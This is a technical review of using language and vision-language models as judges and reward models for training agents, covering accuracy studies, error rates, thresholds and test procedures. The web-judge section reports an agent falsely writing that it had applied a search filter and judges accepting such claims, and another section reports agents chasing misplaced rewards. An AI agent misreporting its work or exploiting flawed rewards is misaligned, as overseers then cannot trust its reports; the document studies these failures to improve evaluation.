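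*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) questions whether the complexity argument applies to language models. If a model answers by approximate retrieval, which means recalling something similar from its training text, the number of steps in a checking algorithm doesn't affect the model's accuracy, so the model could be as bad at checking as at solving.

Early experiments with planning problems supported this doubt. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a language model produced worse plans when it criticised its own attempts than when an exact checking program criticised them. Giving the model detailed feedback on its errors, instead of only telling it whether the plan was valid, made no significant difference.

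*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested plan checking in isolation on five kinds of plan: correct plans, plans containing an impossible action, plans that ran but missed the goal, random plans, and plans written by a language model. For each invalid plan, the model had to name either the impossible action and its unmet conditions or the goals the plan did not achieve. A program called VAL supplied the correct answers. The models sometimes labelled a plan correctly but gave a wrong reason, so a correct verdict does not show that a model followed the steps.

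These experiments predate current models, and checking a plan is harder than checking a trajectory. A plan lists only actions, so the model has to work out their results, which a trajectory would include as observations. The findings are most relevant to judges that receive incomplete records and have to reconstruct part of the state, as they would for a plan.

### Judging single actions in six environments

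Li and Zhong, whose 2025 study found large differences between environments, tested five kinds of feedback:

- binary feedback, on whether a given action is the best available
- preference, on which of two actions is better
- action advising, in which the model names the best action
- goal advising, in which it names the best next state
- delta action feedback, in which it proposes a correction to an action

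Door Key and Four Rooms are common types of gridworld. In Door Key, the agent fetches a key and unlocks a door, and in Four Rooms it finds its way to a goal. Cliff Walking is a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one edge. HierarchyCraft is a text version of Minecraft with 201 possible actions, in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools to obtain a diamond. ALFWorld uses text to describe household tasks such as putting a chilled potato in the microwave. In Robomimic, a simulated robot arm lifts an object.

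Li and Zhong compared the models' answers with those of an optimal policy. In the grids, they found every optimal action with hand-written rules or exhaustive search. In HierarchyCraft and ALFWorld, they used a planning program to find the length of the shortest solution, and counted an action as optimal if the agent could take it and still finish in that many steps.

The robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so they used a policy trained on demonstrations that always succeeded. An action counted as optimal if it came within 0.28 of that policy's action, because random changes larger than this began to cause failures. This ground truth is less certain, since a different movement might also have lifted the object.

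The accuracy of binary feedback, in per cent, was:

| Environment | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 61 | 73 | 100 | 98 |
| Door Key | 78 | 75 | 92 | 100 |
| Four Rooms | 59 | 69 | 66 | 81 |
| HierarchyCraft | 81 | 85 | 88 | 91 |
| ALFWorld | 76 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Robot arm | 47 | 50 | 51 | 46 |

QwQ and R1, both reasoning models, generally did best in the grids and in HierarchyCraft. With the robot arm, all four models scored close to 50%.

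Some of the higher figures overstate how well the models judge actions, because most actions in most states are wrong. In Door Key, the smallest Llama model was right 78% of the time but approved only 7% of the optimal actions. A program that always answered no would have done about as well. In ALFWorld, R1 approved only 15% of the optimal actions. Its other scores imply that about a quarter of the actions were optimal, so always answering no would have been right about 74% of the time, close to R1's 76%. With the robot arm, R1 and QwQ approved almost none of the optimal actions, so a policy trained on their verdicts would get almost no reward for moving correctly.

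R1's result in ALFWorld also suggests that judging is not always easier than acting. When Li and Zhong asked R1 to name the best action, it gave an optimal one 83% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that the binary question asked whether an action was "the best action you can take". Several actions can be equally good, such as opening either of two cabinets, so a model may answer no to one because it would have chosen the other.

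Li and Zhong chose this wording because an earlier version, which asked whether an action was good or bad, led the models to approve helpful actions that were not optimal. The new question produced far fewer false positives, but it may have contributed to the false negatives.

Accuracy also depended on which policy had visited the states being judged. For every environment except Cliff Walking, the figures in the table come from states that an expert policy visited. When Li and Zhong used states from a policy that acted at random half the time, R1's accuracy in HierarchyCraft fell from 91% to 88%, and with a fully random policy it fell to 60%. For the robot arm, accuracy fell from 46% to 27% with the half-random policy and to 24% with the fully random one. The share of optimal actions may differ between these sets of states, which would also affect accuracy. Even so, a judge tested only on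 expert behaviour could do much worse on an untrained policy's attempts.

These results don't translate directly into accuracy on whole trajectories. Judging an action can be harder, because the model has to know whether any alternative would have been better, while a trajectory judge may only have to recognise the final state. But if the final state is out of view, the judge has to keep track of everything that happened. If a model follows each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Newer models have also replaced all those in the study, so its figures indicate what can go wrong rather than what current models can do.

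### Rules, examples and images

Li and Zhong tested how much the models relied on the prompt by removing its descriptions of how the environment worked. In Cliff Walking, including the descriptions raised QwQ's binary accuracy from 41% to 100% and R1's from 74% to 98%. In Door Key, it raised R1's from 94% to 100%, while QwQ's stayed at 92%.

The difference between the two grids depends on what the prompt left out. The Cliff Walking prompt mentioned holes but not their positions, which a model could not work out unless it recognised the grid from its training text. The Door Key prompt left out general rules that the models could guess, such as having to face a key to pick it up. R1 also improved slightly in Cliff Walking, from 74% to 80%, when it received a record of earlier moves instead of the rules.

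Worked examples in the prompt had mixed effects on the accuracy of binary feedback. In Four Rooms, they raised R1's accuracy from 81% to 86% but lowered QwQ's from 66% to 54%. Examples sometimes helped more with other kinds of feedback. In HierarchyCraft, they raised the larger Llama model's accuracy at choosing the better of two actions from 51% to 93%.

Li and Zhong also tried guiding questions, such as which subgoals the agent had achieved. These raised QwQ's binary accuracy in Four Rooms to 71% and left R1's unchanged. But the larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 73% to 50% in Cliff Walking, so a prompt that helps one model may make another less accurate.

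Images helped when the state was hard to describe in words. Vision-language models chose the better of two robot movements 70% to 82% of the time from a single image, while text models did so 55% to 67% of the time from lists of coordinates. But for binary feedback, accuracy from the same image was only 4% to 43%. Adding a record of previous steps raised it to between 45% and 62%. In Door Key, where a few lines of text describe the whole grid, the best vision-language model reached 77% from an image, well below R1's result from text.

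Li and Zhong's examples of wrong answers show why accuracy alone is not enough to tell what needs fixing. In Cliff Walking, R1 sometimes rejected an optimal move because it assumed that the agent should keep well away from the edge, although the task only rewarded a short route. With the robot arm, models often stated the rule for a movement correctly but miscalculated where the gripper would end up. In Door Key, one model misread the symbol for an agent facing right as facing down, and concluded that the agent would hit a wall if it moved forward. A clearer rule could correct the assumption about the cliff, but it would not help with the arithmetic or the misread symbol.

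### Useful rewards from a poor predictor

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on a model's judgements and tested how well models could predict the environment. It used difficult web tasks from MiniWoB, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and robot tasks from the MetaWorld simulator.

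Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways of getting reward from a language model. The model could write a score from 0 to 5, write a reward function as code, or choose which of two observations showed more progress. In the fourth method, a program measured how similar the model's internal representation of an observation was to that of the goal. The researchers used the model's preferences between observations, which they call AI feedback, to train a reward network with the Bradley–Terry model. Only this method produced useful rewards in all four environments. Written scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and similarity did worst overall.

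On the robot tasks, GPT-4o's reward code matched AI feedback only when GPT-4o had both the robot's measurements and background knowledge of the environment. The code led to 76% success with both, but 5% with the measurements alone. Agents trained on preferences from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, reached 72% using only images. That figure appears to come from a version of PaliGemma with extra training, which the next part describes.

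Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose actions directly. It matched AI feedback on the web tasks and did worse everywhere else, even though the preferences came from smaller models. This comparison favours judging, because only the agents trained on AI feedback could learn by acting in the environments. The researchers therefore also trained a language model to act. After a million environment samples, reinforcement learning alone gave it a success rate of 9%, compared with 72% for AI feedback. Imitating expert demonstrations gave 87%, but needed a large set of demonstrations and about 350 times as much computation.

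Two multiple-choice tests measured how well models knew the environment's dynamics. In the first, a model saw an observation and an action and chose which of two observations came next, one correct and the other random. In the second, it saw two successive observations and chose which of two actions had connected them. The models did relatively poorly on both. When they had to write the next observation in full, they were right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

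Some of these errors were unavoidable. The colours that follow a guess in Wordle depend on a hidden word, so even an expert player often cannot predict them. In NetHack, AI feedback worked even though the model failed to predict the next screen. Recognising that an agent has descended a staircase or collected gold takes much less knowledge than describing the next screen exactly.

Klissarov and colleagues compared the learned rewards with a value function, which estimates the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. In a gridworld with a key and a door, the learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained with this reward succeeded much sooner than one rewarded only at the goal. In Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld, the learned rewards correlated more strongly with the value functions of good policies than with those of poor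 ones. A high correlation measured on expert play could therefore overstate how well the reward guides an agent early in training.

How they collected preferences also mattered. In NetHack, they changed the prompt to favour sequences without repetition, so that the agent would explore. This worked when the model compared sequences of observations from the policy as it was training. The agent did badly when the model compared only sequences collected in advance. It also did badly when the reward depended only on the current observation, since a single screen doesn't show whether the agent has just walked in a circle.

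### Adapting to unfamiliar rules

A judge may know a popular game from its training text and still fail when someone changes the rules. Klissarov and colleagues made a version of Wordle called Eldrow, in which the colours had different meanings. The model's preferences correlated very poorly with the value of each state in Eldrow. When the researchers added hints about the new rules to the prompt, the correlation returned to its level in ordinary Wordle.

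They also measured the model's perplexity on a description of each set of rules. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. It was 5.06 for Wordle and 6.97 for Eldrow. The difference is small considering how badly the preferences failed, so a model can predict a description of the rules quite well and still not apply them unless the prompt states them.

When a prompt is not enough, an engineer can fine-tune the model, or train it further, on data from the environment. In a robot task called "sweep-into", agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions for images of the task and trained PaliGemma to reproduce them. About 100 captioned images were enough to greatly improve the agent's performance, and PaliGemma did only slightly worse on general tests of vision and reasoning. Training PaliGemma to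 choose the robot's actions, by contrast, destroyed much of its earlier knowledge.

They describe fine-tuning as a remedy for unfamiliar dynamics, but captions of single images mainly teach a model to recognise what is in them. The result is good evidence that the judge had trouble reading the images, but weaker evidence that a few captions can teach a model how actions change the state. The method also relied on a stronger model that could already describe the task.

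### SELU: a judge that produces its own training data

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SELU*, tried to improve a judge without a stronger model, human labels or reward from the environment. Their system has an actor, which chooses actions in a simulated home, and a critic, which judges the results. Both start as copies of the same vision-language model. The system processes each attempt as follows:

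1. The critic receives the instruction and the last frame, and answers whether the actor completed the task. If it answers yes, the program stores the frame as an example of success.
2. If it answers no, the program asks about the state of the object named in the instruction. The critic then judges the attempt again using its own description. For "open cabinet", it might first answer no, then describe the cabinet as open and change its verdict to yes.
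3. If the answer is still no, the critic looks for another object to which the same verb applies. An attempt that opened a drawer instead becomes a successful example of "open drawer".
4. If it finds nothing, the program discards the attempt.

Li and colleagues call step 2 self-asking. Step 3 is hindsight relabelling. The program trains the critic on the stored frames and the actor on the full trajectories they came from. With the model LLaVA, the results in two simulators, in per cent, were:

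| | Critic's accuracy, before | Critic's accuracy, after | Actor's success, before | Actor's success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR | 55.9 | 83.1 | 49.6 | 69.6 |
| VirtualHome | 44.2 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 94.8 |

Li and colleagues summarise the critic's gains as about 28% and 30%, meaning percentage points. Without hindsight relabelling, the critic reached only 66.2% in AI2-THOR and the actor 57.1%. Another model, Qwen-VL, improved by similar amounts in the same simulator.

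The paper states that the critic always performed better than the actor, and takes this as support for the idea that judging is easier. But in its own VirtualHome results, the untrained critic was right 44.2% of the time while the actor succeeded 68.3% of the time, and the actor was still ahead after training. The two percentages also can't be compared directly, because flipping a coin gives 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, while random actions rarely complete a household task.

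A more serious problem is that SELU re-examines only rejections. Suppose 50 attempts succeed and 50 fail, and the critic accepts 30 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Self-asking might recover half of the 20 missed successes and wrongly change the verdict on four of the 40 rejected failures. The program would then store 40 real successes and 14 failures labelled as successes. Ten of those failures enter the training data without being re-examined, and they train the critic to repeat the mistake and the actor to repeat the behaviour. An engineer could reduce this risk by asking about the object's state after acceptances as well as rejections.

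Every example stored for the critic also has the answer yes. A critic that starts out rejecting too many successes can become more accurate just by answering yes more often. This may have happened with opening tasks in VirtualHome. The untrained actor succeeded at 83% of them, while the critic's accuracy was 35%. If the test used attempts like those, most of the critic's errors must have been rejected successes. After training, the actor succeeded 98% of the time, so a critic that always answered yes would have been 98% accurate on the actor's attempts. The critic's reported accuracy of 83% does not separate false positives from false negatives, so we can't tell from it how much the critic had learned about cabinets.

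The actor's improvement doesn't prove that the judge got better either. On the sitting-down task, the critic's accuracy rose only from 44.5% to 47.5%, while the actor's success rate rose from 56.5% to 93.5%. Li and colleagues also trained a version of SELU with a single model in both roles. It became a worse judge than the untrained model in both simulators, but as an actor it succeeded almost as often as the full system. Most of the actor's improvement came in the first round of training, when the data still came from the untrained critic. Self-asking and relabelling may therefore have helped the actor more than the critic's training did.

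### Tests with newer models

Tests of newer models have mostly used robot videos, and their results vary. *OSCAR* (2026), which introduces a learned simulator for robots, used GPT-5 to judge whole attempts from 32 frames and an instruction. It tested this judge on 100 human-labelled recordings of real robots. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 78 of them, rejecting 90% of the failures but accepting only 66% of the successes. An engineer worried about false positives would prefer this bias to the opposite one, but it would withhold reward from about a third of the successful attempts.

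*RoboReward* (2026) compared its trained judge, also called RoboReward, with general models on the same five-point scale. GPT-5 had a larger average error (0.81 points) than the smaller GPT-5 mini (0.69). The eight-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had an average error of 0.67.

The individual mistakes that *RoboReward* reports are more worrying than the averages. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model intended for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that never opened a drawer and 2 out of 5 to one that did. It also gave full marks to a robot that held a toy above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. In each case, the model misjudged a physical relation visible in the video, and a robot trained on such scores could learn to stop before finishing the task.

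The GPT-5 versions in both studies date from August 2025, so they too are older than the models now available. Good results on recordings also would not show whether a judge could be used to train a policy. For example, *RoboJev* (2026) introduces a judge of robot success that anyone can download, but does not test it in training.

### A test procedure

An engineer can build a test from any environment that records its own state. The following items use the earlier gridworld, with the blue box on (3, 2) and the green box on (3, 6):

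| Test | Example item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a known answer | The agent faces an empty tile and uses "pick up". What is it carrying? | Nothing |
| Next-state prediction | The agent on (2, 4) carries the red ball, faces up and moves forward. Where is the ball? | With the agent on (2, 3) |
| Reversed trajectory | The agent takes the red ball from beside the blue box and drops it on (3, 4). Did it put the ball next to the blue box? | No |
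| Swapped goal | The agent drops the red ball beside the green box. Did it put the ball next to the blue box? Next to the green box? | No, then yes |
| Ranking policies | A scripted agent makes 100 attempts with no random actions, 100 with half its actions random and 100 with all of them random. | The share accepted falls in that order |
| Rules withheld and stated | The red ball is on (2, 3). Is it next to the blue box? Ask with and without the rule that the two tiles must share an edge. | No, both times |

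Questions with known answers should cover what the observations show, what the actions do and what the instruction requires. Some should cover cases where the environment differs from everyday expectations, because a model can answer the others from general knowledge. The answer "nothing" in the first example depends on the fact that "pick up" can fail, which a model could not infer from the action's name.

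For next-state prediction, the wrong options should be plausible. Klissarov and colleagues used random ones, which a model can sometimes rule out because they show a different room or a different stage of the game. If the correct answer is that the ball moves with the agent, a better wrong option is that the ball stays on (2, 4), since the two states differ only in the effect of the action. A judge can fail some of these items and still be useful, so the engineer should give most weight to items about actions that decide whether an attempt succeeds.

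Playing the frames backwards, as Lubana and colleagues did for FoMo rewards, can produce impossible movements, and a judge might reject the result because it looks strange. The table therefore uses a real attempt in which the agent carries the ball away from the box. The engineer also has to check that the reversal changes the correct answer. If the task were to visit a box and return, the answer would stay the same.

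Swapped goals work best in sets of four questions. The engineer takes one attempt that ends beside the blue box and one that ends beside the green box, and asks the judge about each attempt twice, once with the blue box as the goal and once with the green box. A judge that always answers yes gets half the answers right but never all four in a set, and a judge that guesses at random gets all four right in about one set in 16. Both instructions mention objects in the same room, unlike many of the instructions in TOPReward's instruction-sensitivity matrix.

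Another useful test is to reword the instruction without changing its meaning, for example to "place the red ball beside the blue box". The verdict should stay the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is about vision-language judges that fail this requirement.

The ranking test measures whether reward rises with true success over a range of behaviour, including that of an untrained policy. But random actions mostly produce obvious failures, so a judge could rank all three agents correctly and still accept every attempt that ends beside the wrong box. The engineer should add agents scripted to fail, such as one that always carries the ball to the green box and one that always drops it a tile short. Their true success rate is zero, so if the judge often accepts either one, the engineer can identify the error before a policy learns to exploit it.

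The last test repeats the same items with the rules in the prompt. The possible results suggest different repairs:

| Rules withheld | Rules stated | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The model already knows the rules that these items need | Test harder cases |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model did not know the rules, or did not apply them unprompted | Keep the rules in the prompt |
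| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The model misreads the observations or reasons badly | Change the observations or the model |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The longer prompt confuses the model | Shorten the rules |

If stating the rules in the prompt improves the model's answers, the engineer cannot rely on the model's own knowledge of them, and other rules may be missing from the prompt too. The engineer can look for these by adding rules one at a time and recording which items change. Another test is to reverse a rule, as Klissarov and colleagues did with the colours in Wordle, and check that the answers reverse too. If the prompt says that objects touching at a corner count as adjacent, the answer to the last example should become yes. A model that still answers no is relying on its prior assumptions, and may do the same when the real environment has an unusual rule.

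## Measuring the judge's errors before training

A judge with good knowledge of an environment can still mislabel a particular policy's attempts. Before training, an engineer can estimate how often this happens by having the judge label a sample of those attempts and comparing its labels with ground truth.

### Building the test set

The attempts should come from the policy the engineer intends to train, because different agents fail in different ways. An untrained policy produces few successes and few near misses, so the engineer usually has to add some from a person or from scripted agents like those in the previous section. The engineer should keep the added attempts separate, since only the policy's own attempts show how common each kind of failure is.

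The environment's state is usually the easiest source of ground truth to obtain. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a program that checks whether the database ended in the required state. The judge received the agent's actions, the tools' results and the user's replies, but not the result of the check or the correct final state. The attempts came from two kinds of agent, one of which left more detailed records. The researchers also split the data by task, so the judge's rubric was not developed on any attempts at the test tasks.

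Automatic checks can be wrong too. Lù and colleagues compared web benchmarks' own rules with expert labels and found that 16% of the attempts the rules accepted were failures.

Careful human labelling is slow. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 attempts at tasks on computers and phones. Three annotators independently labelled each attempt after going through every screenshot, action and written thought, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each attempt in the final set. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the environment. The judges' prompt included the same rule, which prevented a difference in definitions from looking like an error by the judge.

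Experts also make mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled as successes, and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 12% to 46%. But a judge that correctly rejected such attempts would be marked wrong, so an engineer should recheck the cases in which the judge and the label disagree.

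### Precision and recall

A confusion matrix counts the four possible combinations of outcome and verdict:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Agent failed | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded.
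- Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of successes that the judge accepts.
- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of failures that the judge accepts.

The engineer should calculate these rates for whole attempts, even if the judge answers many smaller questions, because a low error rate per question can still produce errors in a large share of attempts. *RM-VLM* (2026) tracks an agent's progress with a reward machine, a diagram of task stages in which true-or-false labels trigger the moves from one stage to the next. In a gridworld, the researchers flipped each label at random with a fixed probability. Error rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% per label corrupted the record of progress in 15%, 46% and 75% of attempts at one group of tasks. At the 5% error rate, agents' success rate was 36 percentage points higher with a tracker that kept a probability for each possible stage than with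 one that treated every label as correct.

### When successes are rare

Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds. If p is the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. For 1,000 attempts, the results would be:

| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
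|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

An engineer who tested this judge on equal numbers of successes and failures would measure a precision of 90%. If the engineer then used it to select training examples from a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, two-thirds of the selected examples would be failures. To reach 90% precision with that policy at the same recall, the judge would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of failures.

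A test set with many added successes or near misses therefore gives the wrong value for the judge's precision on the policy's own attempts. The engineer should measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each kind of attempt, then combine them, weighting each kind by how often the policy produces it.

### How many attempts to label

A small test can miss a serious problem. If a judge accepts a share f of failures, the probability that it accepts none of n independent failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

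f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a judge accepts none of 20 failed trajectories, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is 14%, so it could still be accepting about one failure in seven. With no false positives, the limit is roughly 3/n for n failures, which gives 3% for 100 failures and 1% for 300. If the judge accepts one failure, the engineer needs about 470 failures to establish the same 1% limit.

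*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports one false positive among 84 criteria in part of its test of a judge and gives the rate as 1.2%. Even if the agent had failed all 84 criteria, the true rate could be as high as about 5.5%.

These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, but attempts at the same task often fail in the same way. Suppose the 300 failures consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the judge's errors within a task have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 failures provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, so finding no false positives would only show that the false positive rate is below about 5%. Adding tasks therefore provides more information than adding attempts at the same tasks. The engineer also needs enough examples of each important kind of failure, because 300 attempts in which the agent does nothing provide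 no evidence about how the judge scores near misses.

Measuring recall requires a sample of successful attempts. If the judge accepts 45 out of 50 successes, its true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 97%, and a policy that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts to produce 50 successes. Precision takes less work to measure, because the engineer only has to check the attempts that the judge accepts, which number 140 in the 5% row of the table above. The 860 rejected attempts contain only five successes, so a random sample of 100 of them would probably include none or one.

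### Choosing a threshold

If a judge accepts too many failures, an engineer can require it to be more confident before it accepts an attempt. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this method in *VLAW* to select training data for a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. A learned simulator generated videos of the robot's policy attempting these tasks. The judge was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model fine-tuned on real attempts with success labels. It was given 16 frames of each video and asked whether the robot had completed the instruction.

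When the judge simply answered yes or no, it was too generous. Guo and colleagues therefore used the probability it assigned to "yes" and accepted an attempt only if this exceeded 0.8. They compared the two methods on 40 trajectories that they had labelled by hand:

| | Yes-or-no answer: accepted | Yes-or-no answer: rejected | Threshold of 0.8: accepted | Threshold of 0.8: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
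| 22 successes | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold raised precision from 65% to 83% and lowered the false positive rate from 44% to 11%. Recall fell from 68% to 45%, so the judge now rejected more than half of the successes. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 65%.

Forty cases are enough to show that the yes-or-no answers were unreliable, but not to measure how reliable the threshold is. With two errors in 18 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is about 1% to 35%. The interval for precision is 52% to 98%. There is also limited evidence that the threshold separated good attempts from bad ones. The threshold removed 11 of the 23 acceptances, including six of the eight false ones, but removing 11 at random would have caught at least six of the false ones about 7% of the time.

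The 55% success rate in the test also raised precision. The robot's original policy succeeded at drawing a circle only 22% of the time. At that rate, a judge with the measured recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 54% with the threshold and 30% without it. The final policy succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 75% for one that learned only from successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy on data selected by the yes-or-no answers, so how much the threshold contributed to this result is unknown.

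A threshold of 0.8 guarantees that 80% of accepted attempts are successes only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the attempts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 succeed. Calibration depends on the success rate. Suppose a judge is calibrated on a test set in which half the attempts succeed, and it gives an attempt a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4:1. If only 5% of the policy's attempts succeed, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:19, and the odds for this attempt fall to 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

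A threshold can also be too strict. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), the researchers trained a video classifier on ten expert demonstrations and used the same demonstrations to set a threshold of 0.9. The classifier then rejected nearly every attempt by the policy, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5. An engineer should choose a threshold using attempts by the policy and measure the error rates on separate attempts, because a threshold will look better than it is on the attempts used to choose it.

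### Judges of web agents

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to test judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks from five benchmarks, by agents built on four language models. Six experts labelled whether each agent succeeded, took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, or repeated itself without making progress. Two people labelled a subset of the attempts and agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

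Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and none reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o using a text outline of the final page, which had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. Its precision ranged from 94.6% on basic office tasks to 63.0% on more complex ones. Part of this gap may be due to the low success rate on the complex tasks, where the experts counted only 9% to 18% of attempts as successes.

The judge's errors could also rank the worse agent higher. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge gave the GPT-4o agent 50.0% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 52.6%.

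Many false positives came from the judge trusting the agent's own account. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. Another had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge described the purchase as complete. A test set needs to include near misses like these.

Newer judges tend to be stricter. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges that write out their answers had 77% to 89% precision on AgentRewardBench but 35% to 65% recall. Kev-4B, a model that outputs a probability directly, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall at a threshold of 0.5.

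A stricter threshold can raise a judge's precision without making it better at telling success from failure. A fairer comparison uses the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. *SeekJudge* (2026) makes this comparison on AgentRewardBench. At the same false positive rate as CUAJudge, an earlier judge, SeekJudge-9B recognised 70% of successes, compared with 54% for CUAJudge, so the improvement did not come from strictness alone.

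### Judges of computer-use agents

OSReward extends this kind of test to agents that operate Windows, Ubuntu and Android as well as websites. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on the full set, in which 43% of attempts succeeded, and on a hard set of 284. Most of the hard cases were attempts that had divided the human annotators. The table shows how often selected judges were right about successes and failures, in per cent:

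| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |

Across all the judges, false positives outnumbered false negatives by three to one. On the hard set, 70% of the attempts were failures, so a program that rejects everything would be right about as often as the best judge, which was right 69.7% of the time. Even on the full set, the best judge's error rates would be a problem when success is rare. If a policy succeeded 5% of the time, only about 30% of the attempts that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be successes.

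Sun and colleagues attribute the false positives to judges relying more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing which screenshots the judges received had almost no effect. Removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points, so the record of actions made up much of the useful text. These experiments show that the judges' accuracy depends on the text, but they don't measure how often a false claim changes a verdict. An engineer could test this by adding a claim of success to failed attempts and counting how many verdicts change.

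Giving the judge evidence from the environment can reduce the influence of such claims. In *APEX-Agents*, the judge received the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and one criterion to check, but not the full trajectory. The judge had 96.7% precision and 98.1% recall. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for OSReward, because the tasks differ and each *APEX-Agents* verdict covers a single criterion.

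Cost also limits the choice of judge. Judging the full OSReward set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents per attempt. At that rate, a million verdicts in training would cost about $100,000. Sun and colleagues trained two cheaper judges, called OS-Shepherd, on the verdicts of stronger ones. The larger version accepted 85.0% of successes and rejected 86.2% of failures on the full set, but rejected only 60.1% of failures on the hard set.

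### Which errors do more harm

Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main measure because false positives teach an agent incorrect behaviour. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested whether false positives really do more harm than false negatives. One experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect a key before leaving through a door. The researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program that read positions from the game, which let them control the errors exactly. In some runs the agent also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score below is higher when an agent earns more reward over the course of training:

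| Extra reward | Learning score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Accurate reward for following instructions | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and accurate reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and small rewards for coming near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration bonus and rewards for instructions completed out of order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

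Huang and colleagues treat an agent trained with only the exploration bonus as the case where every instruction reward is a false negative, since it gets no reward for following instructions. This agent learned much better than the agents that also received false positives. In the last row, agents kept pursuing the reward for walking to the door without first collecting the key that opens it.

The first two rows, however, show when false negatives can do more harm. Without the exploration bonus, an agent that received accurate rewards reached the goal every time, and an agent that received none never did. Missing rewards were harmless only when the agent had another way to learn. If successes are rare and the judge is the only source of reward, rejecting nearly all of them can stop the agent from learning. False negatives also matter more when attempts are slow or expensive, as with a real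 robot. If a robot succeeds five times in 100 trials, a judge with VLAW's recall would keep about two of those successes.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the reward from a percentage of target locations to create false negatives, and added a small reward to the same percentage of the map to create false positives. The false positives did more damage. But a given percentage of the map can include many more places than the same percentage of the targets, so the comparison does not control for the number of errors. They also acknowledge that their long tasks with sparse rewards may exaggerate the effect, and that rewarding partly correct attempts can help an agent explore.

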